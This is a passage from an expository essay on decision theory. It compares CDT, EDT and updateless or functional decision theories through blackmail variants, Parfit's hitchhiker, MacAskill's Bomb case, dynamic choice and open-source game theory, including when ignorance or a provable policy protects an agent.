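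An agent can also be designed to refuse blackmail without policy selection. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, grants that agents known to refuse are less likely to attract blackmail, but thinks it would be insane to refuse once a threat has arrived. He would instead keep CDT and change what the agent cares about, such as by giving it a strong sense of pride, so that blackmailers leave it alone. In the example, an updateful agent will refuse if giving in would cost it more than 900 in self-respect. At 99% accuracy, this agent loses 10, the same as the updateless one. But its pride does not depend on the blackmailer's accuracy, so at 80% it still refuses and loses 200, while the updateless agent loses 80. These figures leave out the injury that paying would have done to its pride.

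### Counterfactual blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar threat against an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher obtains the system's source code and can use it to predict exactly what the system will do. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the system at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the researcher can stop it only if the system sends $100 million in that time. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only when quite sure that the system will pay.

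A CDT agent that learns of the release pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher can read this in the agent's code, and so releases the virus. An agent that selects policies calculates that a policy of paying costs $100 million and a policy of refusing costs nothing, since the researcher would then never release the virus, so it refuses. Soares and Fallenstein call this counterfactual blackmail, because what the agent would do if threatened determines whether the threat is made.

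The researcher needs to predict the agent's response because an unsuccessful threat hurts both sides. Even a risk-neutral researcher would gain $100 million if the agent paid and lose $150 million if it refused, so would release the virus only if payment seemed at least 60% likely. With a fallible researcher, the agent's threshold would also be 60%, from 150/(150 + 100), if the loss were exactly $150 million. This is much lower than in the mail example because the demand is large compared with the harm.

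The timing of the rewrite also matters. If the CDT agent can rewrite itself before anyone obtains its code, it will become an agent that refuses. In a variant that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself only after the researcher has the original code. The researcher predicts what the agent will do with that chance before deciding whether to release the virus. According to CDT, nothing the agent does now can affect a prediction based on the old code, so a rewrite that made it refuse would only expose it to a loss of $150 million instead of $100 million. The agent would have no reason to stop reading its messages either. Depending on how one models the case, it might even pay $49 million to prevent the rewrite.

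In retro blackmail, a CDT agent still loses when it chooses its policy by its prior. Even if it reasons from the moment it came into existence, it counts only what its policy causes, and its policy does not cause the behaviour of the copy that the researcher studies. UDT avoids the loss because it treats the agent and the copy as running the same program. Choosing a policy by the prior was enough against the threat sent by mail, but in retro blackmail the agent must also consider logical consequences.

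### The letter about termites

EDT is open to another kind of extortion, which its critics call XOR blackmail after the logical operation "exclusive or". In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a homeowner hears a rumour that the house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A perfect predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true, and predicts whether the owner would pay $1,000 if sent a certain letter. It sends the letter only if the house has termites or the owner will pay, but not both. The letter explains all this and asks for the money.

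| Owner's policy | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if a letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Refuse if a letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

An EDT agent holding the letter reasons that if it pays, there are certainly no termites, and it loses only $1,000. If it refuses, there certainly are termites, and it loses $1,000,000. So it pays. But paying doesn't change whether there are termites. If the prior chance of termites is 10%, the policy of paying costs $100,900 on average and the policy of refusing costs $100,000. The original example in Soares and Fallenstein is more extreme. A company scandal has a 0.4% chance of happening and would cost $150 million, and the blackmailer demands $100 million. Refusing costs $0.6 million on average and paying costs $100.2 million.

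In *Termite dilemma*, a LessWrong page on the problem, Yudkowsky objects that this is not what people normally mean by blackmail. The sender did not put the termites there and does not threaten to make anything worse. A refuser who receives the letter by mistake therefore suffers no extra harm, so refusing is the better policy at any level of predictor accuracy. CDT refuses even without policy selection, because paying cannot cause the house to be free of termites. An updateless version of EDT also refuses, because under the prior the owner's policy is evidence about when letters will come but not about whether the house has termites.

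An ordinary EDT agent that hears of the scheme early enough would pay to keep the letter from arriving. It knows there is a 90% chance that it has no termites, in which case a letter will come and it will hand over $1,000. Blocking the letter is not evidence about termites, so doing so is worth up to $900 to the agent. It has to act before the letter arrives, because afterwards it will want to pay the $1,000, seeing that as strong evidence that it has no termites.

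The block would also destroy useful information. An owner who knows the scheme can tell from the letter, or from its absence, whether the house has termites. If treating them early would save $5,000, this information is worth $500 on average, and the EDT agent should pay no more than $400 for the block. The updateless owner pays neither for the block nor to satisfy the letter's sender, and still learns whether the house has termites.

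The EDT agent therefore goes wrong twice in this story, but only its wish to block the letter is strategic avoidance of knowledge. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, draw a similar distinction. Their Optional Newcomb problem resembles Skyrms's offer of a look inside the opaque box, except that declining costs the EDT agent $1. The agent pays to stop its later self from taking both boxes. Isaacs and Levinstein find this less damaging to EDT than a case in which the agent pays only for better news.

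In that case, captors toss a coin and will torture a prisoner, John, if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes either red or green. The chance of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. The captors then erase his memory of the round. If John is someone who pays, a red light is weaker evidence of tails, because he may have rigged it. Under EDT, he should therefore pay, even though the coin has already landed and no later decision depends on the light. The argument relies on a disputed view of how John should reason when he does not know which round he is in. If it succeeds, John is paying only to make a red light less alarming. An updateless John would keep his dollar, because by his prior, rigging the light does not make torture any less likely.

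### Parfit's hitchhiker

In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 from a cash machine there. Nothing will force the traveller to pay on arrival, but the driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether the traveller would. Being left behind is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000.

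| Policy on reaching the city | Chance of a lift | Loss with a lift | Loss without one | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 99% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | 1% | $0 | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |

A CDT traveller who has reached the city has nothing more to gain from the driver, and so keeps the money. An EDT traveller also keeps it, because the rescue is already certain and being $1,000 poorer would be bad news. Both can foresee this while still in the desert, so neither can sincerely promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there.

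The traveller does badly because they would know if they had reached the city. Imagine a drug that would leave them unable to tell, when the time came to authorise the payment, whether they were in the city or still in the desert, and suppose the driver predicts what they will do under the drug. An EDT traveller would then authorise the payment, because doing so would be strong evidence of having been rescued, and the driver would nearly always stop. The drug would cut the expected loss from $990,000 to $10,990, so an EDT traveller should be willing to pay up to $979,010 for it.

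The drug is worth nothing to a CDT traveller, who refuses to pay with or without it. By the time the traveller decides, the driver has already left or provided the lift, so authorising the payment can only cost $1,000. A binding contract that takes effect before the driver makes a judgement would help, and a CDT traveller would also pay up to $979,010 for one. In the blackmail example, leaving the mail unopened did protect a CDT agent, because an agent that has not read the demand cannot pay it, whereas a drugged traveller can still refuse to pay.

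An updateless traveller arrives fully conscious, knows that the driver can do nothing more for them, and pays anyway because paying is part of the better policy. They need neither the drug nor the contract. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, calls this costless commitment, since the agent gets the benefit of binding itself without having to arrange any means of enforcement. He adds that it works better the more accurately others can predict the agent.

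It does not take much accuracy in this case. Topper assumes a driver who is right only 70% of the time, and finds that paying costs $300,700 on average while refusing costs $700,000. If the lift is worth B and the price is c, keeping the promise is the better policy when

q > B / (2B − c).

With these amounts the accuracy threshold is barely above 50%, compared with 91% for blackmail at the original stakes. The hitchhiker gives up $1,000 to improve the chance of avoiding a $1,000,000 loss, so even a slight improvement is worth $1,000. Someone who refuses a blackmailer risks 1,000 to save 100, which makes sense only if the risk is small. If the driver judged no better than a coin toss, an updateless hitchhiker would keep the money, since the promise would no longer improve the chance of a lift.

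### What a blindfold is worth

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the transparent version of Newcomb's problem is the same decision as the hitchhiker's in a different setting. Leaving the $1,000 behind when the other box is visibly full corresponds to paying the driver in the city. The payoffs also match if one adds $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's results. For instance, a traveller who gets a free lift corresponds to an agent that takes both full boxes and leaves with $1,001,000.

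Suppose the agent can buy a blindfold before the boxes appear, and the predictor takes the blindfold into account when forecasting the agent's choice. If the predictor considered only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, the blindfold could not help. The results below assume the predictor is 99% accurate.

| Agent | Expected payoff when it sees the boxes | Expected payoff when blindfolded | Most it would pay for a blindfold |
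|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $11,000 | $11,000 | $0 |
| EDT | $11,000 | $990,000 | $979,000 |
| Updateless | $990,010 | $990,000 | $0 |

The EDT agent wants the blindfold for the same reason it declined to look inside the opaque box. In MacDermott and colleagues' causal diagram, the agent's choice is evidence about the forecast only through its general way of making decisions, and seeing the forecast blocks that path.

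The updateless agent would turn down even a free blindfold, because wearing it would lose the agent the $10 it gains on average from the predictor's mistakes. The hitchhiker has no such gain to lose, because a traveller still in the desert has no decision to make.

Yudkowsky and Soares also show that an FDT agent that compares single acts will leave the $1,000 behind when it sees that the other box is full. It doesn't first have to decide what it would do if it saw that the box was empty, because leaving the $1,000 is better whatever it would do in that case.

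Many people still feel that they should pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the vivid image in one story is dying in the desert, while in the other it is money left on a table. Refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life, whereas nobody feels that they owe a predictor anything. They conclude that intuitions that depend so much on how the story is told are weak evidence about which choice is rational.

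## Is it rational to keep to the policy once the facts are in?

An updateless agent sometimes has to act against its interests at that moment. The hitchhiker hands over $1,000 after reaching the city, and the car's owner sells the car for 40 despite knowing it is worth 60. If this is a mistake, policy selection can replace ignorance only for agents willing to make mistakes. The best-known argument that it is a mistake uses a case in which keeping to the policy is fatal.

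### A bomb in the left-hand box

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes an agent that must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to predict its choice. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and otherwise left it empty. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. She wrote in a note that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again, so it has no reputation to protect.

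CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because if the agent's decision procedure produced "Left", the simulation would have produced it too, and the Left box would have been empty.

| Policy on seeing a bomb in Left | Chance of a bomb | Result if there is a bomb | Result if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | 1 in 10²⁴ | Burns to death | Pays nothing |
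| Take Right | Almost 1 | Pays $100 | Pays nothing |

Taking Left is the better policy under the prior unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. People accept much greater risks of death than this to save $100, for example by driving to a cheaper shop.

Bomb has the same structure as the blackmail example, with taking Right corresponding to paying and taking Left to refusing. An agent that would take Right nearly always finds a bomb, while one that would take Left finds a bomb only when the predictor makes a mistake. The accuracy threshold is again harm / (harm + demand), with death as the harm and $100 as the demand. MacAskill makes the harm far greater, but he also makes the predictor accurate enough that refusing is still the better policy.

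A commenter on MacAskill's essay asked what the simulated agent saw, and the answer determines whether the case can count against updateless choice. If the simulated agent saw an empty left-hand box, it took that box, so a real bomb can only result from an error. The agent's response to a bomb then doesn't affect the chance of finding one, so an updateless agent takes Right. The theories disagree only if the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

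### Why critics think the agent should pay

MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain which state it is in and what each act would bring, it should choose the act with the highest utility. Expected utility theory is for handling uncertainty, and the agent in front of the bomb is no longer uncertain. Some people hold that nobody should ever be completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill answers that a similar principle for near certainty would work just as well.

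Schwarz makes the same complaint with lower stakes. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin them if it came out, and can keep it secret by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the victim will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay, because it is too late to avoid the threat.

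The case is less awkward for updateless agents than it looks. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing to pay the dollar is the better policy only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million times. Against any ordinary blackmailer, an updateless victim would pay, just as a victim who updates would. The two act differently only when the blackmailer is more accurate than anyone we have experience of, which is some reason to distrust our intuitions about who is right.

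Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises, and he notes that they disagree about what counts as doing well. He accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population than selfish CDT agents, because they get into fewer bad situations. But he thinks it is fairer to compare the theories within each decision problem, however the agent came to face it. CDT usually does better on that test. In the transparent Newcomb problem, for example, it recommends the better-paying act whatever the boxes contain.

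His own counterexample to FDT is called Procreation. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent in his position notes that he already exists, so he has no children and lives more happily. As in Bomb, the FDT agent accepts a worse outcome to secure something that his evidence has already settled.

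MacAskill also objects to how FDT treats logical consequences. Suppose a predictor goes by nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. This predictor doesn't run anything like the agent's decision procedure, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might print a minus sign wherever an ordinary one prints none, and leave it out wherever an ordinary one prints it. It may be computing the negative of every sum, or its makers may write positive numbers with a minus sign. These objections matter for retro blackmail, but much less for the car sale, which only requires a buyer who responds to the seller's policy.

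### The reply that the policy was best overall

Abram Demski, who has worked on updateless theories, answered MacAskill in comments on the essay. He compares the agent facing the bomb to a gambler who made a bet that was a trillion trillion times more likely to win than lose, and lost. The gambler now knows the outcome, but that does not make it a bad bet.

The comparison leaves out the fact that troubles the critics most, which is that the agent can still pay $100 and live, while the gambler cannot take the bet back. Demski has to hold that an agent that would back out at this point never made the bet. The predictor would have forecast that the agent would take Right, and the agent would almost certainly have had to pay the $100.

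Demski also argues that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it. In Bomb, the predictor's error rate provides that account. If many agents faced the predictor, nearly all of those willing to take Left would save $100. Without the predictor, the choice between burning and paying $100 is a different problem, in which an updateless agent pays.

MacAskill objects that judging acts by the prior leads to absurd choices in everyday life. Suppose an agent used to think it preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. Choosing by the prior would seem to mean ordering avocado. Demski replies that the best policy by the prior is to order whichever sandwich one turns out to like. He is right, because an updateless agent's act can depend on everything it has observed. The example therefore does not show that choosing by the prior goes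 wrong in general. Bomb remains a problem because the best policy by the prior there requires an act that the agent knows will kill it.

Selfishness can also support taking Right. If the simulated agent sees a bomb too, an agent that sees one cannot tell whether it is the simulation. An agent that cares only about itself can then reason that it loses nothing by taking Left if it is the simulation, but burns if it is real. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". The commenter who raised the point thought it was a problem for applying UDT to humans, but not to an AI, since nobody has to build an AI with such values. Another commenter replied that even this selfish agent would want to bind itself to taking Left before opening its eyes. But if it did not bind itself, it is unclear why it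 should act as though it had.

### Three ways to choose over time

Philosophers were studying how earlier plans should affect later choices before anyone proposed UDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses Ulysses to explain their three main answers. Before sailing, Ulysses would most like to hear the sirens without being tied up and then sail home to Ithaca. His second choice is to get home tied to the mast, which is humiliating, and his last is to stay with the sirens forever. He knows their song will make him want to stay.

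A naive chooser starts on whichever plan looks best and assumes they will follow it. A naive Ulysses sails untied and never gets home. A sophisticated chooser predicts what they will want at each later point and picks the best plan they would actually carry out. A sophisticated Ulysses therefore has his crew tie him to the mast. A resolute chooser, in McClennen's sense, adopts the best plan and carries it out even if they would otherwise prefer to abandon it.

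Ulysses is a poor test of resolute choice because the song changes what he wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) has an example with the same problem, in which someone means to save for retirement but prefers one more small indulgence whenever a payment is due. Parfit's hitchhiker wants the same things in the city as in the desert, and has only learned that the driver rescued them.

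The three approaches differ in the car sale, even though the seller wants the same things under each. Suppose an inspection is already booked. The seller can pay to cancel it, or pay for a contract that obliges them to sell at 40 whatever the inspection shows. The buyer can tell how the seller makes decisions. As before, the seller's total includes the 2 saved by not driving a bad car.

| Seller | Plan after the inspection | Total they expect | Total they get | Most they would pay to cancel | Most they would pay for the contract |
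|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Sell either car at 40 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Sell only a bad car | 7 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Resolute | Sell either car at 40 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The naive seller sees no need for protection and is disappointed when the buyer offers only 10. The sophisticated seller is consistent, since they never make a plan that they will later abandon, but they manage this by giving up on the best plan from the start. That is why ignorance is worth 3 to them and the contract is worth 5, while the resolute seller needs neither.

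The economist Peter Hammond argued that an agent that maximises expected utility and updates correctly can plan to follow whatever path looks best at the outset, and will still want to follow it later. The sophisticated seller meets both conditions and still cannot follow the best path. This is compatible with Hammond's argument for the same reason as with Good's theorem. Hammond's decision trees fix the chance of each event independently of what the agent would do afterwards, whereas in the car sale the chances depend on what the seller would do.

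Many philosophers nevertheless regard sophisticated choice as the rational approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of what it could mean to choose against one's own preferences for the sake of a plan. If the resolute seller values keeping to plans at more than 20, they prefer to sell a good car at 40, and explaining the sale requires no special theory of choice. If the seller is bound to the plan and unable to do anything else, they have no choice to make. If neither is true, they prefer to keep the car but sell it anyway, and the objection is that this makes no sense of the word "prefer".

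An updateless agent can answer that its preferences are primarily between policies. It knows that keeping the car would leave it better off now, but it does not accept that this should settle what it does. That answer is coherent, though it will not persuade anyone who thinks a choice should depend only on what the agent can still bring about.

### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

A sophisticated seller can argue that they did as well as they could without a contract. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne used this defence for a case in which Satan divides an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, ever faster, finishing within two minutes. The pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If Eve accepts infinitely many, she has to leave Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Taking any one piece doesn't change whether she takes infinitely many, so she accepts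 every piece and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would have almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

Meacham calls this defence the Binding Principle. He rejects it because agents who can bind themselves have more acts to choose from and so face a different decision problem. A theory's success in that problem does not excuse its failure in the original one. Omniscience would also help agents, but nobody thinks a theory can ignore agents who lack it.

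He does accept a narrower excuse, that no theory is at fault if every theory leads to the bad result when agents cannot bind themselves. But cohesive decision theory, his rule of acting as one would initially have bound oneself to act, allows Eve to stop in time. The same argument applies to blindfolds. A sophisticated seller who inspects the car would have done better by staying ignorant, but a seller who inspects it and follows a better policy also does better. The sophisticated seller's poor result therefore counts against sophisticated choice.

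Unlike resolute choice, Meacham's rule does not require an earlier plan or any special willpower, so it also covers cases like counterfactual mugging, where the agent had no chance to plan ahead.

Several people asked Meacham why an agent should be guided by its initial probabilities when it now has better ones. He replies that they beg the question if they assume that being reasonable means maximising expected utility by one's current probabilities. If they are asking why anyone should accept his theory, he answers that a theory deserves acceptance to the extent that its recommendations are intuitively correct.

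By that standard, Bomb is a serious problem, at least for the evidential version of his theory. It is not a problem for the causal version if the predictor made her forecast before the agent existed, since no commitment by the agent could have influenced the forecast. If she examined the agent during its lifetime, the causal version also implies that the agent should take Left.

Meacham admits that his theory has other odd results, such as its advice to an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a local bar and would most like to go there without drinking. The theory recommends going, even if the alcoholic will probably drink, because it rates a policy by what would happen if the person followed it. A sophisticated chooser would stay at home. Someone with such weak resolve does better to avoid temptation, just as a seller who would not go through with selling a good car at 40 does better to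 skip the inspection.

### Commitment without the claim to rationality

Whether an act is rational may be a separate question from whether to commit to it. MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act was right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing acts. In chess, whoever delivers checkmate wins, but players do better by following rules of thumb about openings and the value of pieces. He thinks FDT's defenders are really looking for the best procedure, while CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts, so they are not direct rivals.

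MacAskill's alternative, Global CDT, assesses acts, characters, rules and everything else by their causal expected utility. On this view, betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. He says that similar things are true of blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker. The traveller who pays the driver acts irrationally, but from a disposition it was rational to have. Demski objects that the best procedures ought to follow the best policies, and the best policies ought to produce the best acts, so separating the levels does not remove the conflict between them.

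A more recent proposal keeps the updateless recommendations but drops the claim that following them is rational. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and a separate theory of commitment would study which choices an agent should have committed to. The agent makes one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. After that, it pays the driver and refuses the blackmailer out of loyalty to its earlier self. In Bomb, it can take Left while admitting that doing so is irrational.

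Treating the policy as a commitment makes the behaviour easier to understand, since people do carry out resolutions that they no longer feel like keeping. It also avoids suggesting that the choice changes what the predictor did. But the commitment is less obviously good than it sounds. A CDT agent has reason to make it only for predictors that have not yet examined the agent, so it would not cover retro blackmail. Whether it should cover such cases depends on the earlier dispute about causal and logical consequences. Calling the policy a commitment also doesn't ensure that anyone could keep to it in front of a live bomb.

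### Does the substitute have to be rational?

The value of a policy depends on what the agent would do and how others respond to that, not on whether the act counts as rational. A seller might sell a good car at 40 because they believe policy selection is rational, because they are loyal to an earlier resolution, or because honour matters more to them than the 20 they lose. If the buyer can foresee the sale, they offer 40 whatever the seller's reason.

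The buyer does not need to be certain that a seller with a good car would accept 40. Suppose they think the probability is c. If they offer 40, they gain 40 on a good car if the seller accepts and lose 20 on a bad one, for an expected gain of 20c − 10. If they offer 10, they get only bad cars, for an expected gain of 5. So they will offer 40 if c is above three quarters. In practice, then, updateless commitment can substitute for ignorance only if the agent is able to keep to it and others can reasonably predict that they will.

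An agent's view of what is rational can still affect what it does. A seller who regards the sale as a mistake has a motive to look for exceptions to the policy once the car turns out to be good, and a buyer who knows this may put c below three quarters. A seller who thinks the sale is rational has no such motive. This gives updateless agents a practical advantage over agents that merely resolve to imitate them, although a strong habit or sense of honour might be just as dependable.

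If policy selection is rational, a fully rational agent never has reason to pay for ignorance under the proof's four conditions, but if MacAskill is right about Guaranteed Payoffs, such an agent sometimes does. A seller who accepts MacAskill's view can still try to become someone who keeps to the policy, as long as they do so before the buyer forms an opinion of them. If it is too late for that, the inspection will cost them 3, so they should cancel it.

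## When does ignorance protect better than a policy?

The informed seller's total of 12 depended on the buyer seeing that the seller would accept 40 even for a good car. Suppose instead that the buyer cannot see this, but can confirm with the only garage in town that nobody has inspected the car. A seller who skips the inspection still sells at 40 and gains 10. A seller who gets the inspection is offered only 10 and, as before, ends up with 7.

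The seller's decision theory doesn't change these totals. An updateless seller would honour an offer of 40 for a good car, but no such offer comes. A policy also covers whether to inspect, so this seller can work out in advance that the best policy is not to inspect the car. They would pay up to 3 to cancel an inspection, just as a sophisticated seller would.

### Proving ignorance and proving a policy

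A buyer may also disbelieve a claim of ignorance. If the seller has not inspected the car but the buyer assumes they have, the buyer offers 10. The seller values the car at 30, so they refuse the offer and gain nothing.

| What the seller does | Total if the buyer believes it | Total if the buyer expects an ordinary informed seller |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the inspection | 10 | 0 |
| Inspects, and would sell either car at 40 | 12 | 7 |

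Suppose the buyer would believe a claim of ignorance with probability a, and a claim to follow the policy with probability b. The policy is then the better choice when

7 + 5b > 10a.

This always holds if the two claims are equally credible, but if the buyer is certain to believe in the seller's ignorance, it holds only when b is above 60%. A policy can therefore replace ignorance even when it is somewhat harder to prove, because the knowledge has other uses and a seller who can't prove the policy still gets something.

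Whether ignorance or a policy is easier to prove depends on the case. Proving ignorance means showing that the information never reached the agent, which is easy when it could have arrived by only one route, such as a sealed envelope, and hard when there were many. Someone who has driven a car for five years will struggle to convince a buyer that they know nothing about it. Proving a policy means showing what the agent would do in circumstances that may never arise. When a seller accepts 40 for a bad car, the buyer learns nothing about whether the seller would have accepted 40 for a good one.

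Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, give an example in which unproven ignorance gives no protection. Two firms choose how much to produce, and the leader chooses first. Each cell lists the leader's profit first.

| | Follower produces the normal amount | Follower produces less |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces the normal amount | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
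| Leader produces more | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the follower cannot see what the leader has done, and the leader knows this, both firms produce the normal amount and earn 6 each. If the follower can see it, the leader produces more, the follower cuts back, and the follower earns only 2. If the leader is unsure but thinks the chance that the follower can see is at most two thirds, there is an equilibrium in which both firms still earn 6. Once that chance reaches three quarters, the leader produces more, and the follower earns 2 even if it saw nothing. The follower would also earn 6 if the leader could tell that it would produce the normal amount whatever it saw, because producing more would then earn the leader 4 instead of 6.

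Institutions sometimes make ignorance provable by destroying records. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) cites a model by Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo in which deleting some past records sustains a market that would collapse if traders could see everyone's full history. It also cites a study of Chile, where a large deletion of loan-default records changed who could get credit and reduced borrowing overall. Enforced ignorance has therefore been used as policy, though the Chilean result suggests it doesn't always increase trade.

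### What makes a policy believable

A policy that nobody can see has no more influence than a single act. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, formalize this using programs that play games on their owners' behalf. Each program receives anything from the other's full source code to no information at all. With full code, a program can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and two such programs do cooperate. With no information, choosing a program amounts to choosing an act, and both sides betray each other. Intermediate cases include being able to query a program without seeing inside it, or knowing only which company made it. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation.

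Access to a program's code helps the other side only if they can make sense of it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Analysing the code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. In a later tournament, programs could simulate their opponents instead, which works because a successful simulation is evidence of what the other program will do. Language models have since made it easier to use an opponent's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language-model agents wrote programs that parsed the other side's code and adapted to it.

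An agent whose code is unreadable can still build a reputation, but only for behaviour that others can observe. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) measures the loss from this limitation in a game between a defender, who chooses a row, and an attacker, who chooses a column. The defender's payoff is listed first.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
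| c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row a is always best for the defender, so an attacker who knows nothing of the defender's habits expects a and chooses B, which gives the defender 2. A defender known for playing a and b equally often would get 6.5, because the attacker would then be willing to choose A. But if outsiders cannot tell a from b, or c from d, the defender cannot gain a reputation for playing b, because they would always secretly play a instead. They can still become known for playing c or d half the time. The defender's best result is then 3.5, which comes from playing a and d equally often while the attacker chooses A and B equally often. Against that attacker, c gives the defender no more than d does, so the defender has no reason to secretly play c instead.

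A car dealer is better placed than this defender because buyers can look at the dealer's record. If half the cars are good, a dealer who updates refuses about half of all offers of 40, namely those for good cars, while a dealer who follows the policy accepts them all. The dealer who updates has about a one in a thousand chance of accepting ten such offers in a row, so buyers can tell the two apart without learning which cars were good, provided the dealer doesn't select which cars to bring to market. Buyers can't test a private owner this way, because a private owner is selling only one car.

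Observation is rarely perfect, and a well-known argument holds that even slight errors ruin commitment. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer attribute it to the economist Kyle Bagwell, who showed in 1995 that if the second mover observes the commitment with a little noise, the first mover loses the whole benefit of committing in any equilibrium where nobody randomises. A second mover who is already certain what the first mover has done will dismiss any contrary sign as an error. The first mover can then break the commitment without consequence, so the second mover should never have been certain of it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer reply that the argument only works if the second mover has no doubts about the first. Real people have some doubt about each other's preferences and good sense, so they pay attention to what they see. This seems right for the car sale, where the buyer begins by suspecting that the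 seller will update.

If none of these methods works, an updateless seller needs to be bound as much as anyone else does. A visible contract to sell at 40 is worth 5 to a seller who has already inspected the car, but only 2 to a seller who could prove ignorance instead.

### Disclosure on conditions

An agent that cannot show how it would use a piece of information may find that nobody will share it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries close to war over territory. The first country proposes a way to divide it, and they fight if the second refuses. The first doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. The second also has a weak point in one of two places. The first would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it will not attack either while the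 two seem equally likely.

The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also find the weak point, so it keeps them out. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little, and the two go to war whenever the army is strong. Both would have been better off with a settlement that reflected the army's strength.

Di Giovanni and Clifton's remedy lets each side submit a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other side's device. The device determines both how its owner will act and whether to disclose the owner's private information. In the equilibrium they construct, if every player submits the agreed device, the devices disclose everything and carry out an agreed outcome. If one player submits a different device, the others disclose nothing to that player and punish them. The second country can therefore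 admit inspectors on condition that the first country's device will leave the weak point alone. The first country learns where the weak point is but does not attack, and both countries avoid a war.

They prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives every player at least as much as they could secure while the others punished them and hid information from them. This includes every efficient outcome (one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse) that meets that minimum. Earlier models let players commit to acts but not to disclosure, so they had to exclude outcomes in which someone would gain by lying about their private information. Here players must disclose the truth to get the benefits of the agreement.

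A device that accepts only exact copies of itself would reject a trustworthy player that runs a different program. Di Giovanni and Clifton therefore also describe a program that runs the other players' programs to check whether they would disclose and cooperate. It sometimes cooperates without checking, so that programs simulating each other don't loop forever. This makes it slightly exploitable, but the probability of skipping the check can be very small.

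Both versions require an agent to prove that the code it has shared is the code it runs on. Sharing code can also reveal the information the agent wants to protect. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for strategy separate from the private information, or running copies of the agents in a sealed environment that releases only their decisions and deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on anything else. In 2023 they judged that no human institution or AI system was transparent enough to meet their assumptions, and they present the model as an ideal to work towards. Until agents can meet it, the two countries may do better with inspectors who can count troops but have no access to the weak point. This is a form of provable ignorance, and it works only if the inspectors can count the troops without learning about the weak point.

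### An adviser that makes its client worse off

The same problem can arise when an adviser holds the knowledge. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study an AI that advises a defender against an attacker. Their main theorem covers a broad class of games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides can read the advice. They prove that if the advice is good enough to give the defender an optimal strategy in every such game, an attacker with at least as much computing power can use it to work out their own optimal strategy.

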